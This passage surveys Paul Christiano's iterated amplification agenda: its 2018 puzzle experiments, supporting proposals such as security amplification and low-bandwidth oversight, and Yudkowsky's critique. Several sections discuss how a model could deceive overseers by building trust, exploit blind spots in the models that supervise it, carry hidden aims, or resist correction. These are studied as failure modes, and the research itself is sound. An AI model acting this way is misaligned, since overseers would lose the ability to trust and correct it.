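The first experiments tested whether the loop works at all without a score like the result of a Go game. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried it on five puzzles with known solutions, which they withheld from the model and used only for comparison.

In the simplest puzzle, each of 64 items points to an item, and the question is where you end up after *k* jumps from item *x*. A rule for splitting this is easy to write. For five jumps, ask where two jumps from *x* lead and call the answer *y*. Then ask where two jumps from *y* lead, and make one more jump from there. The other puzzles work in a similar way:

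| Puzzle | Question | How the rule splits it | Times the researchers used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do *k* jumps from *x* lead? | Make half the jumps, then the other half, plus one if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up its definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
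| Wildcard search | What do the values of all binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the cluster that contains *x*? | Find a point between *x* and the labelled point, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step of the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

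No human took part. A hard-coded algorithm did the splitting in place of a person. Because a real person's time would be expensive, the researchers also trained a second network to imitate the algorithm, so that they could consult the algorithm itself less often. Four processes then ran side by side:

1. The algorithm answered some questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded each sub-question and answer.
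2. The second network learned to predict the algorithm's choices from these records.
3. The second network and the model together answered many more questions.
4. The model learned to predict the answers from step 3.

The model was given all the facts of each puzzle, such as the full list of links in a network. It learned only from answers it had helped to produce, right or wrong, and was never given correct answers from outside the loop. The splitting algorithm didn't have access to the whole puzzle, but it could request single facts, such as where one jump from *x* leads, and the replies were always correct.

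At first the model answered at random, so the only reliable answers were to questions that needed no help from it, such as those with two or three jumps. Once the model had learned these, it could help with slightly longer questions, and so on. The researchers also increased the puzzle size in stages from 8 to 64, moving on when the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Errors build up along the way. If the model gets two-jump questions right 98% of the time, a five-jump question that relies on two of them comes out right only about 96% of the time.

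Besides dividing the question, the full rule for shortest path queries the model for a promising first step, finds an alternative, and keeps whichever one the model rates as closer to the destination. The model can therefore improve on its early estimates by comparing them, which is close to what search does for AlphaGo Zero.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Amplification learned to solve all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers. But supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed the splitting algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times. If paid experts did this work instead, the smaller number could be affordable and the larger one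 would not be. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples than the puzzles did, but they also expected the advantage to hold, because splitting a task with help can't be harder than doing the whole task without it.

The result is good evidence that the loop can be stable, which wasn't obvious because the model learns from a target that depends on the model itself. It is almost no evidence about whether the scheme works outside puzzles. The researchers wrote the splitting rules themselves, and they say the experiments don't shed any light on whether people can split interesting real tasks. They also started with a set of questions broad enough to include every sub-question the rules would produce, but the designer of a real system would have to construct such a set. The algorithm had no values to pass on, so the experiments could not show whether a model keeps the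 values passed on to it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as being in its "very early stages" and said that the team planned to involve real people later.

### The two assumptions

The scheme assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones and that the system stays aligned through each round of amplification and distillation.

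#### Hard questions split into easy ones

OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and keep splitting until someone only has to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues give a longer example, comparing two designs for a public transit system. The sub-questions cover usefulness, cost and possible risks, and cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person combining the answers has to decide, for example, which risks are acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these judgements from how she combines the answers, at the same time as it learns about transit.

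"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) argues that its main assumption, that several copies of an agent can together outperform one copy, is weaker than it looks. The copies don't have to divide the work efficiently. If ten of them do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth imitating. They can also work one after another, so tasks that can't be done in parallel aren't ruled out. Human organisations outperform individuals despite office politics and people protecting their careers, problems the copies wouldn't have.

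This makes it plausible that one round helps. Reaching very high ability takes many rounds, and each of them has to help. Zhu defends this stronger claim with a chain of estimates. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could perhaps prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If thinking 100 times as long makes up for every 20 points of IQ, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A big enough tree could supply that much thinking. But the chain assumes that extra time can always make up for lower ability, which is what a sceptic would dispute. Christiano thought this held only above some threshold, which he believed people above a certain level of intelligence reach and chimpanzees don't.

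He also looked for cases where amplification gets stuck, which he called obstructions. In one artificial example, a person's brain holds a random table that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to read the table is to dictate a string to her, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If each round of amplification lasts an hour, nobody can dictate a string longer than 3,600 bits, so no number of rounds will reveal the values of longer strings.

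A more realistic obstruction is writing a textbook on general relativity with people who each have one day and have never learned calculus. None of them will understand the theory by evening, so the understanding has to be spread across the group, but individual members must still write sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said in 2016 that this sounded like a hard problem. Skills that people can't explain are also hard to divide into subtasks. A translator knows which phrase sounds right but often can't say why, so she can't split that judgment into smaller questions. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano thought that the tree would probably have to fall back on brute statistical regularities at some point. A person could check that such a regularity usually holds without knowing why it does.

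Ought, a research lab that later argued for rewarding the steps of reasoning, set out to test with human volunteers how far tasks can be split into smaller ones.

#### Alignment survives each round

Amplification might produce a misaligned system even if every copy in it is trying to help. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants decides to do this by increasing views, and another group, which doesn't know the goal is revenue, counts every view three times. MIRI published a similar objection by Yudkowsky, that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned.

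Distillation can also go wrong, because a copy is never perfect. If each round has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that later rounds can't repair, the chance of avoiding every such flaw over 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Christiano defended the proposal by arguing that a new model is more capable than any one of the copies that helped to train it, but less capable than the whole group of them working with a person. The group should therefore be able to detect any scheme the new model devises, and it can take over the random audits from the human overseer. Zhu stresses that most of the safety is supposed to come from this oversight, and that imitation mainly serves to get each new model started.

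A new model trained on the group's ratings can learn to exploit the group's blind spots, while one that only imitates the group has little to gain from finding them. The 2018 experiments used only imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need reward. In those cases, the flaw in ordinary training on human ratings returns at a higher level of ability.

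Christiano also hoped that a small flaw in one round would tend to disappear in later rounds, which would make the 37% above far too pessimistic. He thought that an assistant that cares somewhat about being correctable would want to become more so, and would check with its overseer when in doubt. He had intuitions for this but no proof, and Zhu reports that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it were false. He wrote separate proposals for making groups of copies more reliable and harder to attack.

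Opinions on the odds of success differed widely. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as capable as the best of their kind at perhaps as high as 50%. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* considered safe distillation the hardest part and gave a 5% chance that building a very capable system this way would take at most twice as long as building one without regard to safety, 30% for at most ten times as long and 60% for at most a hundred times. These were personal guesses, but they rested on the argument that a careful developer has to choose a distillation method that people have reason to trust, while a careless one can use the strongest method available.

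## Supporting proposals of the amplification years

Iterated amplification left open how to combine the copies, keep their errors from multiplying, protect them from manipulation, and make sure that together they knew enough to judge the model they were training. Most of Christiano's posts between 2016 and 2020 were about these problems. He put three of the resulting schemes in the last part of his 2018 sequence, under the heading "Possible approaches."

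### ALBA

ALBA, from early 2016, was the first version of the scheme precise enough to write as a program. Christiano had previously described bootstrapping in prose, where readers can easily overlook steps that nobody knows how to carry out. By October 2016 he had put the loop of amplification and distillation into code. Distillation was to combine imitation with reward, but nobody had a learning algorithm that could do this well enough, so the code contains a placeholder. A toy version replaces the placeholder with a program that stores whatever a person has done and asks her about anything new. That version runs, though its author suggested that users would struggle to get it to do anything.

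Christiano wrote in the notes to the *alba* code that it had "a number of deal-breaking problems" and would certainly not produce an aligned system if someone used it with powerful AI. He expected either to fix these problems or to learn that ALBA was unworkable. Instead, the name fell out of use but the design survived in the iterated amplification of 2018, which is ALBA with its components left unspecified.

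One critic of the principle argued that it makes no sense to keep an agent "aligned" while making it more capable, because the two aren't separate properties. For example, a measure of human happiness may be perfect in ordinary circumstances, but a more capable agent will create circumstances in which the measure was never any good. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* argues instead that parts of ALBA are hard to analyse formally. To analyse amplification, researchers would need a model of people as agents with limited computing power, and there was no such model under which a tree of humans consulting one another would work.

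Doubts about the amplification algorithms haven't always extended to the intuition behind them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates the 2014 idea of an agent that does only what its supervisors would want from the algorithms that were supposed to produce one.

### Reliability amplification

Amplification makes a system more capable but less reliable. If ten copies contribute to an answer, each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad contribution spoils the result, then the answer is bad about 10% of the time. A model that imitates this system inherits that failure rate, and ten copies of that model working together give a bad answer about 63% of the time.

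Christiano's remedy, published in October 2016, was a discussion followed by a vote. Three copies talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Say each copy fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and two sound copies always outvote a bad one. The group fails only when at least two copies fail:

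3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, but an answer that depends on ten such groups would still fail 25% of the time. If each copy fails only 1% of the time, the vote lowers the rate to 0.03% and ten groups together fail 0.3% of the time, so errors shrink with each round. With these numbers, the scheme needs copies that start with a failure rate below about 3.5%.

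The copies' failures are probably not independent, because three copies of one model have the same blind spots. If half of the 10% comes from questions that every copy gets wrong, the vote fails 5.8% of the time, and adding voters can't bring that below 5%. Voting makes failure more likely on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of failing on a question, the majority fails about 65% of the time.

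Christiano knew this and meant the vote only for failures that happen at random. In a 2018 essay, *Universality and security amplification*, he gave the example of waking up one day in a million with an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Ten copies of him would be unlikely to have the urge on the same day, but a clever argument that turned one copy against the group would turn all ten. One reader wondered how much the vote would fix, since most conceivable failures are reactions to a particular input.

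Other difficulties remained even with random failures. If 99 different answers are good and one is bad, the copies may not agree on a good one, and then there is no majority. In a long task, choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands, so the copies have to build a shared plan that any of them could finish. The copies also need to be about equally able, because two humans debating a malicious superintelligence will probably lose. Criticising one another's proposals also takes time away from the task.

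Christiano reduced the trade-off to an inequality. Say a round of amplification adds Δ′ to ability and multiplies the failure rate by *R*′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ from ability and divides the failure rate by *R*. The two together make progress if

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

If amplification makes failures ten times as common and voting makes them a hundred times rarer, one vote can offset two rounds of amplification. For the system to become more capable overall, the vote must reduce ability by less than the two rounds add. Christiano thought it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that this condition would hold. He also noted that training on reward is less vulnerable to occasional failures. An overseer who errs 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, and the agent should still avoid terrible actions.

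Christiano funded the one outside project that took up the question. *Announcing the Farlamp project* set out a plan to add overseer failures to the 2018 amplification experiments, switch the training from imitation to reward, and find out when amplification makes failures more common. In a first experiment on easy tasks, a tiny model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. Most of the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes. The researcher left alignment work in 2020, when the paper was still being planned.

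Taking a majority vote over several answers has since become a common way to make language models more accurate, but engineers used redundancy to guard against computer errors long before Christiano did. He added a discussion that builds a shared plan, and nobody seems to have developed that idea.

### Security amplification

A clever argument that works on all ten copies is an example of what Christiano called an attack, a series of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. The messages might threaten the agent, trick it or exploit a flaw in its interface. A model trained to imitate people inherits their weaknesses, and one trained on their approval may search for those weaknesses to win it.

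Security amplification is meant to make a group of copies of an AI harder to attack than any single copy. The group splits each message into simpler pieces, so that no copy reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. If this works, an attack on the group has to be more complicated than an attack on one copy. Each round of amplification and distillation then makes the simplest successful attack more complicated, until nobody could find one.

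"Simpler" needs a definition. Christiano imagined generating questions by some random process and let *µ(Q)* be the probability that the process produces question *Q*. The complexity of the question is

*k(Q)* = −log *µ(Q)*

A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the process generates a large question and then draws one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. Sub-questions shared by many large questions are therefore simple. For example, "When did it happen?" could come up while asking whether some event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as it leaves out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Christiano was sure this definition wasn't the right one and hoped for a better one.

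He also estimated how many questions a team could test for attacks. A person who tries a random question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 in a year, so ten people could try 2 million. People who deliberately hunt for attacks should find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he concluded that a team could check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰.

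One hypothetical attack is a phrase, "not playing solitaire," that ruins any copy that reads it or even thinks of it. If each copy sees a single word and answers the others' questions about it, the group can work out what a sentence containing the phrase means without any copy reading the phrase. The copies can also vary their own wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer them into producing the phrase.

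A misleading argument is harder to guard against, because someone has to judge whether it holds up. Christiano hoped the copies could judge it abstractly, by asking whether conclusion *x* follows from premises *a* and *b* without reading all three together. An argument might get through anyway if it convinces people, a description of how it convinced them also convinces them, and so on at every level. He thought such arguments would limit the method, though he wasn't sure they should count as misleading.

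Even a complete success would remove only weaknesses that came from the human. Any that the learning algorithm introduced would remain.

Later researchers have worked on the same problem by other means. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, warns that most alignment plans rely on helper models to train or check a main model and will fail if the main model exploits them. It rates the main model's ability to exploit its helpers as high under the imitation form of iterated amplification. It rates that ability as medium under ordinary training on human ratings, but the incentive as high.

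Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, discusses a method that keeps sampling from a language model until a classifier accepts an output. Ziegler credits Christiano with the idea behind this work, that alignment divides into overseeing models well and avoiding rare catastrophes, but the method doesn't split up the input. *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, looks at using more computation on each answer to resist attacks, which matter more now that models browse the web and send emails. Like Christiano's proposal, this approach uses more computation to gain security, but it does so by having a model spend longer on an answer, while his depends on no copy of the model seeing the whole attack.

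### Meta-execution

Security amplification needs a way to answer a question that no single copy has read in full. Christiano's proposal for this was meta-execution. The copies work on messages made of text and numbered pointers, and a pointer leads to another message or to another copy. A copy can do four things:

1. Open a pointer and read the message behind it.
2. Create a new copy.
3. Send a message to a copy and read the reply.
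4. Finish by replying to whoever asked the question.

Suppose a long email arrives asking for a refund. The first copy sees only "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving [2]?" and asks a new copy, "What does the sender of [2] want?" That copy asks other copies about each paragraph, those copies ask about sentences, and the answers travel back up. The system assembles its reply in the same way, down to questions such as "What is the first character?" Each time a copy views something or sends a message, it uses one unit of a budget, perhaps a billion units for the whole job. A copy that runs out must answer at once.

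Nothing in the system ever changes. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the original copy, which has no memory of the exchange, alongside a new one that remembers it. A copy doesn't need to know who else is using a message, because nobody can alter it, so the copy only has to answer its own question honestly and helpfully.

Christiano spent part of a summer trying the method as a way to write programs. He came away more optimistic about the general idea but unsure whether it would be practical soon. In his 2016 essay on security amplification, he called it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all. In a later note on that essay, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He didn't explain why in the note. A likely reason is that people have abilities they can't break into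 smaller steps, a problem he discussed at length in 2018.

### Low-bandwidth oversight

In most descriptions of amplification, the overseer reads a whole document and thinks about it for between 15 minutes and a day. She can use everything she knows, but an attack can be as long as the document. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed restricting what she reads. One reader named the restricted version low-bandwidth oversight.

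Each copy may read only questions from a fixed set, small enough for people to test for attacks. With 10⁸ possible questions, a copy could read any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and with 10³⁰ it could read about seven. The copy handles everything else through pointers. Since the set is finite, someone could record the human's answer to every question and replace her with a lookup table.

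Under the restriction, the system loses any skill that people can't split into smaller tasks. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the agenda, gave the example of translation. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted the loss, hoping that such an "impoverished overseer" could still learn anything it needed from outside sources, provided that enough copies of it could reason about any subject.

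He had some evidence from three plays of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, and defends this by claiming that two lines in the image meet at about 60 degrees. Their claims get smaller until the dispute is about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. The same chain of claims, followed in reverse, would let copies that each see one pixel recognise a cat.

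If the method works, a table of answers to simple questions would be a small core from which a system could build any kind of reasoning. Christiano thought finding such a core was the most valuable thing MIRI's kind of research could do. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use a core people understood.

The restriction also changes the human's role. Amplification was originally appealing because a model would learn to reason as people do, but people reason partly by habits they can't explain, and the restricted overseer can't use those habits. Someone would have to work out in advance how to reason explicitly. Splitting questions carelessly can even undo the safety benefit. For example, "What does the user want?" and "What would best satisfy those wants?" are each harmless questions, but if separate copies handle them, together they produce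 an agent that pursues its own estimate of the user's goals.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered a prize for arguments that his approach would fail. The first obstacle he listed was that important parts of human thinking might be too big for amplification. Low-bandwidth oversight faces this obstacle directly.

Computer security has adopted a similar separation. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Some defences keep this untrusted text away from the model that makes the plans, which refers to the text only by labels. These defences protect an agent while it works, whereas Christiano intended to use the restriction to train a more capable successor.

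### Ascription universality

An overseer can catch a model's deception only if she has the information the model has. Suppose a model makes true statements for years to win people's trust so that it can exploit that trust later. Its record is a good reason to believe it, so an overseer who looks only at the record will be fooled. To judge the model properly, she has to know what is going on inside it.

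In *Towards formalizing universality*, an essay from 2019, Christiano tried to define the property that an overseer needs. Roughly, a question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. The definition works in three steps:

1. Take any simpler computation and any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it.
2. Let the system examine the computation and answer questions.
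3. Check whether anyone who had heard the system's answers would still learn something from the beliefs attributed to the computation.

If nobody ever would, the system passes. The second step matters because the system only has to extract what the other computation knows, and doesn't need to know everything beforehand.

Christiano thought that the safety of iterated amplification depended largely on whether HCH, the ideal tree of consulting humans, has the property he called ascription universality. Nobody proved that it does. The definition depends on the knowledge of whoever compares the two systems, and he discussed with readers whether a guarantee that holds only from some ignorant point of view would be worth having. He expected the right definition to change with its use. One reader, who couldn't reconcile two versions, asked *What is the connection between these two definitions of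 ascription universality?* Another wrote a long explanation that presented the idea chiefly as a good question with a partial answer. The question reappears in his next major proposal, eliciting latent knowledge, but the formal property doesn't seem to have been developed further.

### Learning the prior and imitative generalisation

Even a well-informed overseer can check only some of a model's answers. Developers train a model on questions they can check and then use it on others, where its answers depend on how the network generalizes from its training. Christiano's 2020 essay *Learning the prior* proposed using human judgement, rather than the network, to decide how to generalize.

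Suppose that a hospital has X-rays with known diagnoses, and that most of the pneumonia cases came from a scanner that prints a mark in the corner. A network may learn to look for the mark. Christiano's method searches for a written explanation, *z*, that does well on two counts:

log *P(z)* + Σ log *P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)*

The first term is how plausible a person finds the explanation before seeing any data. The second adds up how well she could predict each diagnosis *yᵢ* from its X-ray *xᵢ* if she believed the explanation. With invented scores, where a number closer to zero is better:

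| Explanation | Plausibility | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloudy patch in the lung means pneumonia | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A mark in the corner means pneumonia | −20 | −8 | −28 |

The explanation based on the mark fits the data slightly better, but no doctor would believe it, so the method selects the first explanation. People then use that explanation to diagnose a random sample of new X-rays, and a model learns to imitate their diagnoses. Because the sample comes from the same set that the model will work on, the model doesn't have to generalize to a different kind of data.

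Beth Barnes, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and later founded METR, restated the method in January 2021 as imitative generalisation. The name fits because the model generalises by imitating how people would.

For difficult subjects, the explanation might be too long for anyone to read, or might be a neural network. People would then need amplification or something like it to consult the explanation. When a reader asked in 2021 whether iterated amplification was still a current approach, Christiano replied that imitative generalisation was closely continuous with it and had basically the same ceiling, which was whatever HCH could do. He added that the method clearly didn't handle every case without a lot of difficult further work, and that he was turning to the hardest cases. No published experiment appears to carry out the whole procedure.

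### What became of them

Christiano recorded a flaw in each of ALBA, meta-execution and imitative generalisation. He reworked ALBA into a larger scheme, and he doesn't seem to have announced that any of the others had failed. Some years after the 2016 essays, a LessWrong reader searched the forum and found one passing mention of either security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. Another commenter compared the two ideas to a bureaucracy, which might not behave well as a whole even if every agent in it did.

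| Proposal | Last substantial text | Later work found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBA | Code and essays, 2016 | Its design continued as iterated amplification | Absorbed |
| Reliability amplification | 2016 essay, reprinted in 2019 | One project with Christiano's funding, ended in 2020; ordinary majority voting is widespread but older | Lapsed; went quiet |
| Security amplification | *Universality and security amplification*, 2018 | Work on the same problem by other means | Lapsed; went quiet |
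| Meta-execution | Essays of 2016 and 2018; later note | None that uses it for training | Lapsed; Christiano judged it insufficient on its own |
| Low-bandwidth oversight | *Universality and security amplification*, 2018 | Similar separation in defences against prompt injection | Lapsed as a training method; went quiet |
| Ascription universality | *Towards formalizing universality*, 2019 | Readers' explanations and questions; no proof for HCH | Lapsed as a formal property; its question moved to eliciting latent knowledge |
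| Learning the prior (imitative generalisation) | Essay, 2020; Barnes's restatement, 2021 | No full experiment | Lapsed; Christiano found cases it didn't handle |

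## MIRI's objections and the end of his work on amplification

The most detailed criticism of iterated amplification came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing with Christiano about the scheme in private. MIRI published his write-up of 16 March 2018, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse, so he couldn't see any concrete version in which every part worked at once.

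### Wanted behaviour and nothing else

Yudkowsky admired one feature of the scheme, that it learns by copying people. If developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can test it by running it. But the program would still pass if it also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. Developers can reward what they can check, and they have no simple score for "solves the cube and does nothing else." Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem, and he thought difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a careful project. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its work would have only the properties of the person's own work.

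Christiano agreed about exact copies but thought them implausible and wasn't relying on them. He hoped to solve the problem in two other ways. One was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer can see enough of how the model reached an answer to notice a hidden side effect. For instance, a model that explains the answer to the overseer might share weights with the model that produced it. The other was to search for situations in which a model would behave terribly, or to understand its internals well enough to rule them out. He called both problems hard and said that if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed." Nobody had a working method for either in 2018, so his reply shifted the difficulty to problems on which he thought progress was more likely.

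### Copies that are slightly wrong

If the copies aren't exact, it matters how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points dumber, as long as somebody knew this was the only difference. He was not at all comfortable with a copy that people merely can't tell apart from a human, because it could do anything that people can't detect, which he thought covered "an enormous amount of lethal territory."

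He also argued that copying someone is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats the nineteenth-century Go player Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By this reasoning, a system that could copy even ordinary people thinking for a day would already be very powerful, and developers would have to trust it before they could use it to build anything trustworthy.

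Christiano answered that imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place," but that he wanted to arrange things so that mistakes made the system less competent, not less aligned. In a later exchange about Alex Zhu's FAQ, he added that nobody would have to align a very powerful system from scratch, because the gap between the smartest system people already trust and the next one would always be small. That helps with the later rounds, but the first model still has to come from a learning algorithm strong enough to support them, and Yudkowsky worried that such an algorithm might immediately produce a model with hidden aims.

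The two men had once discussed a brute-force remedy. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hope that at least one was honest, and test them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated the cost for a tree that sends a quadrillion messages. Suppose a dishonest predictor picks a billion of these and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by a false message. That lets about a thousand false messages through, but the predictor has to take the one-in-a-million chance away from what the person would really write. Each comparison with a real person therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by only 0.999999:

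| Comparisons with a real person | Odds in favour of the dishonest predictor, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 |
| 7 million | about 0.001 |
| 14 million | about 0.000001 |

Yudkowsky thought the test would need the full 14 million comparisons, because among a million predictors some dishonest ones would get lucky. He suspected it might even need that many for each bad predictor. Each comparison takes a person a whole day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of labour.

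Christiano guessed that a mathematical trick could reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor, but the guess hardly mattered because he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed," while Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme that ran 20 times slower than its unsafe rivals.

### Groups of aligned parts

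Yudkowsky based his best-known objection on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the room orders a meal, the man's own taste in food has no influence on the order, because he doesn't know he is placing one. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky's objection was that if they work out how to do something that none of them understands, their good intentions can't affect how the group uses it. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy," and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and not unfair.

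Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever output gets the highest rating. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process. He granted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that this would leave him with the original problem.

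One LessWrong commenter took Christiano's reply as a claim to have removed the pressure altogether, and said this was why he didn't trust Christiano not to destroy the world. Christiano answered that removing it was his goal, and that he was struggling with several ways it might return: people might optimise deliberately to stay competitive, ideas might spread through the tree because they were good at spreading, and a copy of a person might occasionally start scheming.

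Another reader observed that companies already produce work that no single employee could do, and behave only moderately badly, because the executives have a rough view of the whole. This suggests that a tree would be safer if the people near the top kept an overview. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which concerns subjects that nobody in the tree can understand in a day.

### One day of thought

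Yudkowsky asked how the tree could discover anything hard. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and have only one day to work. He didn't see how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it to someone without calculus. The workers could follow rules that simulated a more intelligent machine, but then the machine would be doing the thinking and its alignment would be unknown.

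He also described a Go program that finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to reach in one pass what the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second for another 200 steps, and so on. If the original program stops improving, its successors will stop there too, since they get no information from outside the loop about who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he thought that people, even short-lived ones, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

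Part of this disagreement was about how long each member of the tree has to work. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one reader argued that emulating a human mind in software would take at least a year of expert reasoning, which a tree could supply only by treating its members as "human transistors." Christiano asked whether the reader believed that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, but he didn't believe that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could, because they would spend all their time catching up on what the others had done.

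Unlike Yudkowsky, who doubted that a tree could learn something new, Wei Dai showed that a tree could lose skills its members already have, such as translation, because people can't split them into small questions. Christiano credited this as a tight impossibility argument. He accepted the loss, as long as the tree could learn such skills again from data. His later difficulties began with that step, because the overseer then has to be able to follow the learning.

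He thought that experiments could settle the rest. In 2018 he expected good demonstrations of people breaking down such problems within one or two years. Two years later, when someone asked whether they had appeared, Christiano said they had not and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped, even on easier physics questions. This was the only one of Yudkowsky's objections that ordinary experiments could have tested, and it was still open at that point.

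### Corrigibility

The rest of their disagreement concerned corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano believed that corrigibility has a simple core that should be easy to teach. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the core is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but that training on labelled examples would be very unlikely to find it. He thought almost any way of thinking well leads a mind away from deferring to others. For example, he imagined people raised from childhood to respect an alien that eats babies. However deep their respect, they would stop deferring to the alien once they had thought through what they cared about.

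He also appealed to human evolution as a case of selection that produced the wrong goals. Christiano thought the comparison proved little, because evolution involved no attempt to avoid that result. Developers can test a model in situations where the goal they want and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, and can use a system almost as smart as the model to supervise its training. He also considered corrigibility an easier target than a precise goal, just as it is easier to breed an animal to be docile than to breed it to care about one particular thing. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with familiar methods.

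Neither of them had evidence from systems anywhere near as capable as the ones they were discussing. The FAQ lists a formal account of corrigibility among the main open problems.

Christiano ended his replies by accepting most of Yudkowsky's claims about the problems, but not his claims about what Christiano believed. He argued that any other approach would meet the same problems. He described MIRI's work on decision theory and similar foundations as procrastination, unless researchers planned to give up large-scale machine learning. Yudkowsky thought the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

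### When Christiano changed his mind

It would be natural to conclude that the critique persuaded Christiano to give up on amplification, but the dates don't support that well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | He discusses at a workshop whether a tree could translate a language its members don't know |
| Mid-2017 | He still thinks something like iterated amplification could work without many big changes |
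| Early 2018 | He believes the scheme needs more fundamental ingredients |
| March 2018 | Yudkowsky writes his critique |
| Later in 2018 | Christiano publishes the amplification experiments and collects his essays into a sequence |
| 2019 | *Towards formalizing universality* |
| 2020 | *Inaccessible information*, then *Learning the prior* a month later |
| January 2021 | He leaves OpenAI |
| March 2021 | *My research methodology* |

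The entries for 2016 to early 2018 come from Christiano's recollection in the comments on *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). If his memory is right, his doubts began around the time Yudkowsky was writing his critique, or earlier, and he went on publishing about amplification for more than two years. The critique describes several earlier private conversations that may have influenced Christiano, but he doesn't say they did.

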